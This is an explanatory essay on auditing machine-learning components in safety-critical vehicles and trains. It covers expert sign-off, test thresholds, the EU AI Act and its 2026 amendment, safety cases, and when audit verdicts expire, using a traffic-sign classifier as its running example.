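The main advantage of reading a definition as most informed readers would is that a supplier cannot rely on a private interpretation of its own text. If most informed readers think "all weather" includes snow, the test has to include snow, even if the supplier's expert signed a statement that rain was enough. Customers also see the definition without knowing what the expert meant by it, so it makes sense to hold the supplier to their understanding.

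But the average informed user is hypothetical, and Schweighofer and colleagues do not explain how an auditor would find out what this person thinks. The auditor could show the definition and some borderline pictures to a group of informed readers. With 20 readers, at least 15 would have to give the same answer to establish a majority view at the usual 5% level (two-sided), so close cases would remain unresolved. Even if 15 readers agree that the definition excludes snow, the other five may think it includes snow. A quarter of drivers might then trust the display in snow, so the developers should rewrite the definition.

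Expert sign-off is quicker, and a named person is responsible for it. An expert can also notice what the definition leaves out. For example, an ordinary reader knows what "heavy rain" means but probably doesn't know that a camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, which blurs the signs. But if the expert signs without giving reasons, other people have nothing to check.

The two approaches are compatible, and an auditor of Req. 7 needs both. Informed readers can settle which conditions the definition covers, but experts are needed to judge whether the test pictures resemble those conditions.

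Counting can replace some of this judgement. The Fraunhofer catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends measuring how well the data cover the domain, for example by dividing it into a grid and checking that every cell contains data. Under the catalogue, developers should justify their coverage target, and may argue in words only if they can justify why numbers will not work. For the sign classifier, four strengths of rain, three light conditions and 43 kinds of sign would give 516 cells, and the rain test's 2,580 pictures would put five in each.

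A test set can cover every combination of operating conditions and still contain them in the wrong proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* requires test cases to match the domain statistically as well as cover it, and proposes a model that assigns probabilities to parts of the domain. Such a model would break the experts' task into smaller questions, such as what share of driving takes place in heavy rain at night. Auditors could check many of the answers against weather records and traffic counts, which they cannot do with a general statement that the test is representative.

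### How reliable expert judgement is

Experts often disagree about what they see. In Krause and colleagues' study of eye photographs, a group of ophthalmologists deciding by majority vote identified only about 84% of the cases that retinal specialists had agreed, after discussion, showed moderate or worse disease. One common reason was that the ophthalmologists had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

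The raw rate of agreement can also be misleading. Suppose two experts look at 100 filtered pictures, each calls 80 of them realistic, and they agree on 74. If they had given their answers at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

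A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these experts hardly agree about which pictures are realistic. An auditor who asked only one of them would not have discovered this disagreement.

Experts can also be too sure of themselves. People are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. An engineer who estimates how often a display will mislead drivers rarely gets such feedback.

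In Roger Cooke's "classical model", organisers test experts' calibration before relying on them. Experts give a range for each real question and for others whose answers the organisers already know. The organisers give more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should. In a 2018 review of 33 such studies, Abigail Colson and Cooke found that most experts failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level. Weighting by performance usually gave better results than weighting everyone equally, although other researchers have disputed how large the advantage is.

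For the rain test, an auditor could show experts pictures of roads where rainfall was measured and ask, for each picture, for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true rainfall. If only six of an expert's ten ranges contained it, the auditor should be wary, because a well-calibrated expert would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time.

Other methods focus on how experts influence each other. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol, they make a private estimate, discuss it as a group and then make a second private estimate. The discussion lets experts share what they know, and the private estimates make it harder for a senior colleague to pull everyone towards one number.

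These methods take several experts and often several days, which is too much for every audit of a display at ASIL A. They would make more sense for a supplement on traffic signs that many auditors could use. For a single audit, it may be enough to ask two or three experts separately and to record:

- each expert's name, employer and source of payment
- the exact question and what material the expert saw
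- the answer before any discussion, with a range and reasons
- any change afterwards, and any disagreement that remained

Some disagreements between experts do not need to be resolved. If three experts define heavy rain as 10, 20 and 50 millimetres an hour, the auditor can film signs under sprinklers at all three settings. If the classifier passes all three tests or fails all three, the choice of definition doesn't affect the verdict. If the verdicts differ, the report should give all three, so that the regulator or customer can see that the outcome depends on how much rain the car has to cope with.

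### A medical trial with goals fixed in advance

Medicine offers an early example of a clearer division of roles. Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors look for this damage in photographs of the eye. The AI system IDx-DR was designed to diagnose it in a primary care clinic without a doctor interpreting the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of such damage. Graders at an outside centre in Wisconsin supplied the correct diagnoses.

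The trial had performance goals for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Abràmoff and colleagues reported these results:

| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

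The system could also use the pictures of 96.1% of participants. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised in any field of medicine.

The specificity result is convincing because even the lower end of the interval is above the goal. The sensitivity result is weaker. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would reach 87.2% or more in almost one trial in five, so the trial did not establish with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%. A plan that fixes a goal in advance therefore also has to specify whether the observed value or the lower end of the interval must exceed it.

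The company was closely involved in the trial. Healio's *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018) identifies Michael Abràmoff, the first author, as the founder and chief executive of IDx, which developed the system. The safeguards were that the goals were set before the results were known, an outside centre provided the reference answers, and a public authority decided whether the system could be released. The German sign audit had none of these safeguards, but as a demonstration it needed them much less.

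Other companies have since followed this route. A preregistered study of a rival system, EyeArt, included 942 people in 2017 and 2018, and the FDA cleared the system in 2020.

An audit of traffic signs needs experts for judgements about the threshold and the conditions, which are harder than labelling. Almost anyone can label a clear picture of a stop sign, and in a downpour the test team can walk up to the sign and look. The retinopathy graders did not have to judge the threshold or the conditions, and their labels are not evidence that 85% was the right goal.

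### Independence

ISO 26262 has four levels of independence for people who review safety work:

| Level | Who does the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, but the review itself is only recommended |
| I1 | Someone other than the author, and the review is mandatory |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team who reports to a different superior |
| I3 | Someone from outside the department, with separate management, resources and authority over release |

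For the overall functional safety assessment, the standard sets no independence level at ASIL A, I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. But it requires I3 for reviewing the hazard analysis at every ASIL. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL, and a mistake there could weaken every later check. The same reasoning applies to the threshold and severity in Req. 7. A careful test cannot make up for a threshold that is too low, so someone independent should review these choices even at ASIL A.

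A reviewer at I3 can still work for the carmaker. An outside auditor is further removed but usually depends on the client for payment and future work. Independent domain experts are harder to find, because the people who know most about a particular camera often work for the company that makes it.

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) piloted an audit procedure on two systems from members of their own research consortium. One system gave engineers a ranked list of recommended settings to choose from for a safety-relevant component, such as an electrical actuator that moves a heavy object. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine-learning developer and the lead designer of the user interface. They could not examine all the data and models from development because some were no longer accessible. They recommended that the company document its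 thresholds for acceptable performance.

The second pilot concerned GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with exercises and stops if it classifies their facial expression as pain. The participants were the project lead, a robotics researcher from the project and the ethicists who had assessed it earlier. The project was at too early a stage for the auditors to examine its data and models, so the audit mainly produced a list of what the developers should document.

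In both cases, people from the project could explain things that outsiders would have struggled to work out. But Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that such audits rely heavily on the audited organisation's own specifications, which can create blind spots. If the developers of a sign assistant never thought of spray from lorries, their specification will not mention it, and an auditor who only checks the specification will not notice the omission. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest having developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, so that auditors can challenge its assumptions. Auditors can also design their own tests, although this makes audits harder to compare.

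One of their recommendations for the first pilot would also help with expert sign-off. The company could shuffle the ranked list and see whether engineers still picked the top entry, to find out whether they relied too much on the system. An auditor could similarly show domain experts several versions of the simulated rain in random order, without saying which one the supplier prefers or how the classifier scored. A supplier's engineer could then contribute knowledge with less opportunity to favour the product, but the auditor should still choose at least one expert from outside the company.

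Schweighofer and colleagues write that a reliable assessment depends on qualified assessors as well as an independent institution. An auditor of the three example requirements has to understand statistical tests, read the code that splits the data and know the limits of heat maps. Few people can do all of this well, and Benbouzid and colleagues recommend a team with different backgrounds. Customers also need a way to recognise a competent team. In other industries, they can look for accreditation, which means that an official body has confirmed an auditor's competence for a particular kind of assessment. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme for AI was not yet accredited in 2025.

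### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Four articles bear directly on who decides:

| Article | Requirement | Who decides in practice |
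|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose | The provider chooses both |
| 10 | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" | The provider, without a statistical definition to follow |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and declare the accuracy in the instructions | The provider, unless a standard sets a level |
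| 43 | Have the system assessed before it goes on the market | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system |

Article 9 legally requires the threshold to be set before testing, which protects Req. 7 from a threshold chosen to fit the results. But it leaves that choice to the company, which has the most to gain from a low threshold, and does not require the company to consult domain experts.

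A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need a notified body, especially where no harmonised standard exists or the provider has not fully applied one. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the assessment follows the existing law on that product. Buscemi and colleagues note that self-assessment and notified-body assessment both require evidence that others can verify, from design through to monitoring in use.

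Article 10 is the hardest to apply consistently. While legislators were negotiating the Act, TÜV AUSTRIA's *Position Paper EU AI ACT* (2023) warned that the definition of representative data would allow different organisations to reach different conclusions about the same system. The adopted text still does not require a random sample from a defined domain, which is how Schweighofer and colleagues would interpret representativeness. Under the same text, one notified body could accept 2,580 filtered pictures while another required pictures taken in real rain.

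Harmonised standards are supposed to reduce this freedom. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows them. If such a standard defined how to show that test data are representative, the committee that wrote it would in effect decide something that the German procedure leaves to domain experts.

### What changed in 2026

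The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk rules. Its stated reasons include that the standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

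The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. The amendment did not change the duties in Articles 9 and 15 described above, or the words "sufficiently representative" in Article 10. But it lets the Commission limit some requirements for products covered by specific laws that already provide equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

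The changes to Article 43 have more effect on who decides. A manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, but only if it also applies harmonised standards or the Commission's "common specifications" covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, it has to use another procedure. The delay in the standards therefore affects who assesses a product as well as how.

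The amendment also addresses the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can assess AI in them too, provided an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes describes what each body can assess, with separate codes for AI that processes text, sound, or images and video. The codes are a sensible start, but they don't distinguish between domains, so a body with the code for images could have experience with X-rays and none with pictures taken through a wet windscreen.

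### Why cars are mostly outside the Act

Almost none of this applies directly to the sign assistant, because the laws on vehicle approval are in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products under that section. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under the vehicle laws. The European Union treats cars this way because they already have their own approval system.

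The amendment also moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For vehicles, the same is expected only "in due course".

When it does, it may be unclear whether a sign display is covered. The amended definition of a safety component includes AI whose failure would endanger people and excludes AI that serves only convenience or non-safety user assistance. A supplier could argue that the display is a convenience because the driver can still see the road. An auditor could reply that a driver who trusts a display showing 120 in a 60 km/h zone is in danger. Which of them is right also depends on how drivers use the display.

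Member states can allow tests of such systems on real roads to check them against the AI Act's requirements before these become binding for vehicles. The tests could supply the pictures of real rain that the German audit lacked. But until the vehicle rules change, the Act does not require a carmaker to set the threshold for Req. 7 in advance, explain who chose it or have an outsider check the choice.

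## From single verdicts to a judgement on the whole system

In the published audit, the sign classifier failed Req. 7 on the worst-case error and passed Req. 30 on independent datasets and Req. 33 on explained decisions. Alagarswamy and colleagues gave no overall verdict and no rule for deriving one. They applied only three of the catalogue's 50 requirements, so even three passes would not have been enough for an overall verdict. But a carmaker has to decide whether to put the classifier in the car.

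### Rules for combining verdicts

The simplest rule is that every applicable requirement has to pass. The catalogue suggests this rule, because Alagarswamy and colleagues explain the mark "++" as a need to implement the requirement. Under this rule, the carmaker would have to reject the classifier. But the rule counts every failure equally, so a missing change history would block a component as surely as misread stop signs. Good components would also fail more often by chance as the number of tests grows. Suppliers and auditors then have a reason to weaken individual thresholds until everything passes.

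A points score would avoid this but would be worse, because it would let a pass on one requirement offset a failure on another. Passing two requirements out of three would give a score of 67%, but keeping the datasets separate doesn't make up for misreading wet signs.

Another rule allows a fail if something else in the car compensates for it. Alagarswamy and colleagues allow for this by letting the threshold depend on the car's other safeguards. But compensation works only for some requirements. A device that blocks doubtful readings could make up for a fail on Req. 7, but nothing in the car can make up for a fail on Req. 30, because leaked test data cast doubt on the other results. A catalogue that allows compensation should therefore mark which fails can be compensated for.

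The third possibility is an argued judgement, in which the developers argue in writing that the system is safe enough and the auditor decides whether the argument holds. The rain result then counts as evidence against one step of the argument. This rule is the most flexible, but it also depends most on the auditor's competence.

### Responding to the rain failure

Under any of these rules, the developers have to deal with the rain, and each way of doing so makes different parts of the audit out of date.

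| Response | What the auditor has to test again | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with rainy pictures | Every measurement of the network, the heat maps and the independence of the enlarged datasets | The threshold and the other parameters |
| Exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain | The mechanism that switches the display off, and accuracy in the worst weather still allowed | Results for conditions that remain in the domain |
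| Add a monitor | The classifier and monitor together, in rain and in clear weather | The check of the datasets, if the monitor was not trained on them |
| Lower the threshold for a recorded reason | The classifier, on new rainy pictures | The results for the other requirements |

Retraining can change all of the network's eleven million numbers, so the network may improve in rain but make new mistakes in sunshine. Req. 30 also needs another check, because the new training pictures may come from the same drives as the test pictures. Retraining on real rain is still probably the best response here, because the original training data contained so little of it.

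Excluding heavy rain makes the system's safety depend on how well it detects the rain. Suppose a sensor switches the display off for 95% of the signs that the car passes in heavy rain. If the classifier misreads 21% of the remaining 5%, drivers see a wrong sign for about 1% of these signs (0.05 · 0.21).

A monitor checks the component's output while the system is running. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) describes one for railway signs. After a neural network detects a sign, conventional image-processing code checks whether the sign fits a specification written in advance. On generated images, the monitor raised precision considerably and lowered recall only slightly.

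A similar monitor could blank the road-sign display when a reading looked doubtful. Suppose it blocked 80% of the classifier's wrong answers in the rain and 5% of its right ones. The display would then show the right sign for about 1,929 of the 2,580 test pictures, a wrong one for 110, and nothing for 541. It would be right 94.6% of the time when it showed a sign, but it would show the right sign for only 75% of all pictures. Whether it passed Req. 7 would depend on how the auditor counted blanks, so the auditor has to decide that before the test.

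Blocking answers can also make a system safe but useless. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train that stopped whenever its network reported a stop signal. Without further safeguards, the train was safe in every run, but only because it stopped for signals that did not exist and never made progress. But where a safeguard based on known signal positions did not apply, the train could still run past a stop signal that the network had missed.

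Lowering the threshold does not change the classifier, so the reason for lowering it has to come from outside the test. It could be an experiment showing that drivers ignore wrong readings in heavy rain, or evidence that the assistant corrects single errors by combining several pictures of a sign.

### Safety cases and the six stages of AMLAS

The main alternative to a checklist is a safety case, which engineers have long used for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. They often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a claim about safety into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also records the context and assumptions under which each claim holds.

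AMLAS, the York method from which SMIRK's developers took their 93% limit, applies this to machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

| Stage | What the developers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
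| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measures for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, in rain, fog and glare too |
| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that do not exist in Britain; add synthetic pictures of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Train models, record every decision and choose one | Weigh missed signs against false alarms |
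| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that its developers have not used | Find out how much fog the model can cope with |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model in its final hardware and plan how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after converting the model to a smaller format |

Each stage adds a part to the argument. In the example, missing a stop sign could cause a collision. The developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then use this limit and the number of frames in which each sign appears to work out how often the detector has to recognise a sign in a single frame. A test result supports the claim that the detector meets this rate. The developers also have to support separate claims that the test data are sufficient, that the test platform resembles the real one and that the people verifying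 the model worked independently of its developers.

This makes weak links easier to find. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed detections in one number. A detector with no false alarms can reach 0.90 while finding only 90% of stop signs, so a score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the safety requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to show that their chosen value satisfies the original requirements.

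In this form, the German audit would show that the 79% result leaves the claim about rain unsupported. The check of the datasets would partly support the claim that the test was fair, and the heat maps would add little support. The audit would also show that nothing supports the claim that 90% accuracy is enough for drivers. The checklist did not reveal this gap because none of its three verdicts was about the threshold.

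### Objections to checklists and to arguments

An unsafe system can satisfy a checklist if the list leaves out what makes the system unsafe. SMIRK's top requirement, for example, did not include stopping in time. Defenders of checklists can reply that authorities add requirements after each failure, and that a list keeps auditors from forgetting known problems. This defence works well for mature technology, where most of the dangerous faults have already occurred somewhere, but less well for learned components, which have a much shorter record.

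An argument has the opposite weakness, because its author can start with the conclusion. A supplier who has to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people behind the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

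One reply is to make authors record the objections as well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach called Assurance 2.0, which explicitly deals with "defeaters" (reasons why a claim might be false) and treats evidence probabilistically. For the rain test, one defeater would be that the filter does not resemble real rain. The developers would have to answer it with evidence or leave it open for everyone to see. This helps only if someone with no stake in the product also writes defeaters, because a supplier can easily list only the ones it knows how to answer.

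AMLAS also provides a safeguard called argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details. A supplier who uses one cannot drop the claim about test data unnoticed. But Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. People can also fill in a template without thinking, which reduces it to a checklist.

The two methods therefore work best together. A checklist can cover the known mistakes, such as pictures of the same sign in two datasets, while the safety case sets out why the remaining risk is acceptable for this use.

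### Why a component's pass does not settle system safety

A detector can read every stop sign correctly and still cause a crash by misjudging where a sign is. Paterson and colleagues describe a sign beside a motorway that applies only to cars taking the exit. If the detector gets the sign's position slightly wrong, the car may brake on the main carriageway.

A system can also be safer than its parts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* proposes several independent detection channels for freight trains, so that one can detect what another misses. The benefit depends heavily on the channels being independent, which the 2023 study assumes. If two channels each miss one obstacle in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain that blinds both,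 they miss the same obstacle about once in 200 cases.

An auditor who has only the component cannot tell which of these situations applies. The auditor therefore has to record, with the verdict on Req. 7, the assumptions made about the rest of the car, and someone has to check them once the car is complete.

### Safety objectives for learned components in aircraft

Aviation engineers set an upper limit on how often a dangerous event may occur and divide this limit among the parts of the aircraft. So far, they have done this only for hardware, while for software they prescribe how rigorously developers must work. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, proposes giving learned components numerical limits as well.

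The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The derivation goes from the aircraft down to a single image:

1. Failure of the warning is a minor hazard, because the pilot is also looking out for signs. The limit is one failure in 1,000 flight hours.
2. An analysis of how the parts can fail gives the sign detector a share of this. The detector may overlook a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
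3. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.
4. The network may miss the sign in at most 10% of single images.

The last step uses the binomial distribution. The system overlooks a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images:

P = Σ C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵

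This is a quarter of the permitted probability. A miss rate of 12.4% per image would reach the limit. Pai calculates that the developers need at least 26,393 independent samples to show that the measured rate is close enough to the true one, although other statistical methods could reduce this number.

The formula assumes that errors in the 12 images are independent, but errors tend to continue from one image to the next, as in the lane-centring example. In the extreme case, the network would miss one sign in ten in all 12 images. Its miss rate per image would still be 10%, as required, but the system would overlook signs 500 times as often as the limit allows.

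Pai recognises that the images are not independent. He defends the formula as a way to set requirements but stresses that developers cannot use it to verify them. An auditor therefore has to test complete approaches to a sign. By the rule of three, confirming the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The method also leaves out false alarms for now, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic.

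The same calculation applies to the rain result. If the road-sign assistant needed six correct readings out of 12, and its classifier was right 79% of the time, it would fail on about one sign in 190, assuming the classifier's errors were independent. But a drop on the windscreen could spoil all 12 pictures, in which case the assistant could fail on one sign in five. The carmaker needs recordings of complete approaches in the rain to find out where the real failure rate lies between these figures.

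### Combining evidence to meet a numerical target

No single test can show that a car meets such a target. In 2019, Simon Burton and colleagues therefore proposed treating the target as a contract. In Pai's summary, the component guarantees a certain performance as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. For the sign classifier, the assumptions might be a clean lens and a minimum picture size, and the guarantee might be a maximum error rate.

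Several kinds of evidence then have to work together:

| Evidence | Example for the sign classifier | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates | Accuracy on rainy pictures | An estimate for the tested conditions |
| Tests for known weaknesses | Attacks and replaced backgrounds | Reasons to trust or doubt the estimate for other pictures |
| Checks on development | Separate datasets | Reasons to believe that the test was fair |
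| Tests of safeguards in operation | A monitor or rain sensor | The share of remaining errors that reach the driver |

Suppose the display may show a wrong sign in at most 1% of cases. Tests show that the classifier misreads no more than 3% of pictures that fulfil the assumptions, and that a monitor blocks 80% of these errors. Another 2% of pictures violate the assumptions, for example because the lens is dirty. A second check rejects 90% of those, and the auditor cautiously counts the rest as errors. The total is

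0.98 · 0.03 · 0.2 + 0.02 · 0.1 ≈ 0.8%

The display only just meets the target. If the monitor blocked half of the errors instead of 80%, the total would be about 1.7%. The monitor therefore needs to be tested as carefully as the classifier, on the errors that this classifier makes.

The dataset check does not appear in the formula, and no sensible number would represent it. It determines whether the auditor can use the 3% at all. Burton and other colleagues later used a form of logic that tracks uncertainty to judge whether a component fulfils its contract, but Pai points out that they did not explain how to derive the target.

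### The driverless-train project safe.trAIn

From January 2022 to March 2025, the German safe.trAIn consortium, led by Siemens, tried to build a safety case for a much more demanding system, a driverless regional train that had to detect people and large objects on the track. Driverless metros already exist, but they run on closed lines, while a regional train can encounter a fallen tree or a person crossing the rails.

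TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD derived the test criteria from existing standards. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, reports for TÜV Rheinland that the railway rules for the whole train still apply when some of its parts use machine learning. The obstacle was the software standard EN 50716, which advises against machine learning at all four of its safety integrity levels, the railway counterpart to the ASIL. Developers who use it anyway have to justify this for their own application. They can use measures from other standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, but have to prove that these are effective enough, because no level has a ready-made set.

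The assessors could not simply adopt limits from driver assistance or European aviation guidance either, because those limits apply to systems that support a person, while this system was meant to replace the driver.

The project organised its evidence by listing known problems with AI and working through them one by one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates the method with the network that finds the track in camera images. For concerns such as wrong labels, unsuitable synthetic data and lack of robustness, the paper sets goals, turns them into verifiable requirements, and assigns measures that supply the evidence. The method combines a checklist of concerns with an argument that the developers have dealt with each one.

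TÜV Rheinland then assessed the safety case as a trial. The work started late because test data were missing. Röhrig found the argument unconvincing in several places:

- the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds
- the heat maps, whose interpretation was highly subjective
- the size of the tests, their statistical significance and how well they represented real use

These are also the main weaknesses of the traffic-sign audit, although safe.trAIn had far more partners and a full safety argument. Evidently, evidence can still be missing after a full argument has been written. It was also unclear whether combining the system's components improved its overall performance, and nobody had checked whether the software tools used for training were reliable.

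According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the detector itself did not yet meet its functional requirements, especially the detection range of 600 metres. Trains need this range because they brake slowly. A train that slows by 3.6 km/h every second needs 600 metres to stop from about 125 km/h, not counting reaction time. A detector with a shorter range could be accurate within that range and still detect obstacles too late for the train to stop.

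Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the consortium wanted to demonstrate the procedure and did not aim for a complete safety case. The project did not seek approval, so it should not count as a failed attempt to get it. TÜV NORD considered the procedure suitable in principle but thought it needed more thorough work, above all to prove that the safety measures are effective.

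The most useful idea for other audits may be a new section in the technical safety report, which the project called "Section 2½". It covers dangerous malfunctions that testers have found but developers could not fix, often because changing the training would have had unwanted side effects. An entry in this section would show a carmaker whether a fault is easy to repair, which a plain fail does not. The rain failure would belong there if retraining did not help.

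Both testing companies concluded that assessing such systems involves less checking against rules and more expert judgement. That makes the result harder for the supplier to predict and for anyone else to reproduce.

### When a verdict expires

A verdict applies to one version of a component, in one system, for one use. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, also from safe.trAIn, argues that training data can never cover every unusual case, so developers will keep changing their models. The 2023 paper therefore calls for a process that repeats verification and safety assessment along with development. For the sign assistant, the main changes would have these effects:

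| Change | What the auditor has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | All measurements and heat maps, and Req. 30 if the data changed |
| Same network in a smaller format | Performance tests on the car's own hardware |
| New camera, windscreen or sign detector | All tests with pictures, using pictures from the new equipment |
| New kinds of sign, or sales in another country | The definition of the domain, the data and the tests |
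| Display now also controls the car's speed | The hazard analysis, the ASIL and the threshold, then any test that the new threshold affects |

The last change is easy to overlook because the classifier and its test results stay exactly the same.

Small updates do not always require a full audit. If developers only convert the network to a smaller format, the evidence about the datasets remains valid, and a back-to-back test of the two versions can show where to look for problems. Such a test is less reassuring after retraining, because the network may have changed most on images the test does not include.

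A verdict can also stop being valid when nobody has changed the product. Signs fade, lenses get scratched and towns install new street lighting. Pai notes that such drift can change a network's miss rate, so the limit holds only while the inputs resemble those the developers assumed. Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring the component's performance in use, and separately checking whether the original safety requirements still make sense. They cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that was found, after its introduction, to pose a new hazard, because it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to revise their hazard analysis, and repeating the original tests would not have prompted them to do so.

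Detecting a moderate decline in the sign assistant's accuracy would take a manageable amount of work. Someone would have to check about 220 randomly chosen signs to have a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The car cannot check its own readings, so the manufacturer would need to save pictures and have people label them, or compare the readings with a reliable map.

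The auditor should therefore write the conditions for expiry into the verdict, including the network's fingerprint, the camera model, the permitted use and the drop in accuracy that triggers a new test. A fixed expiry date is also sensible, because a manufacturer that does not monitor its cars will not notice when the other conditions for expiry are met.
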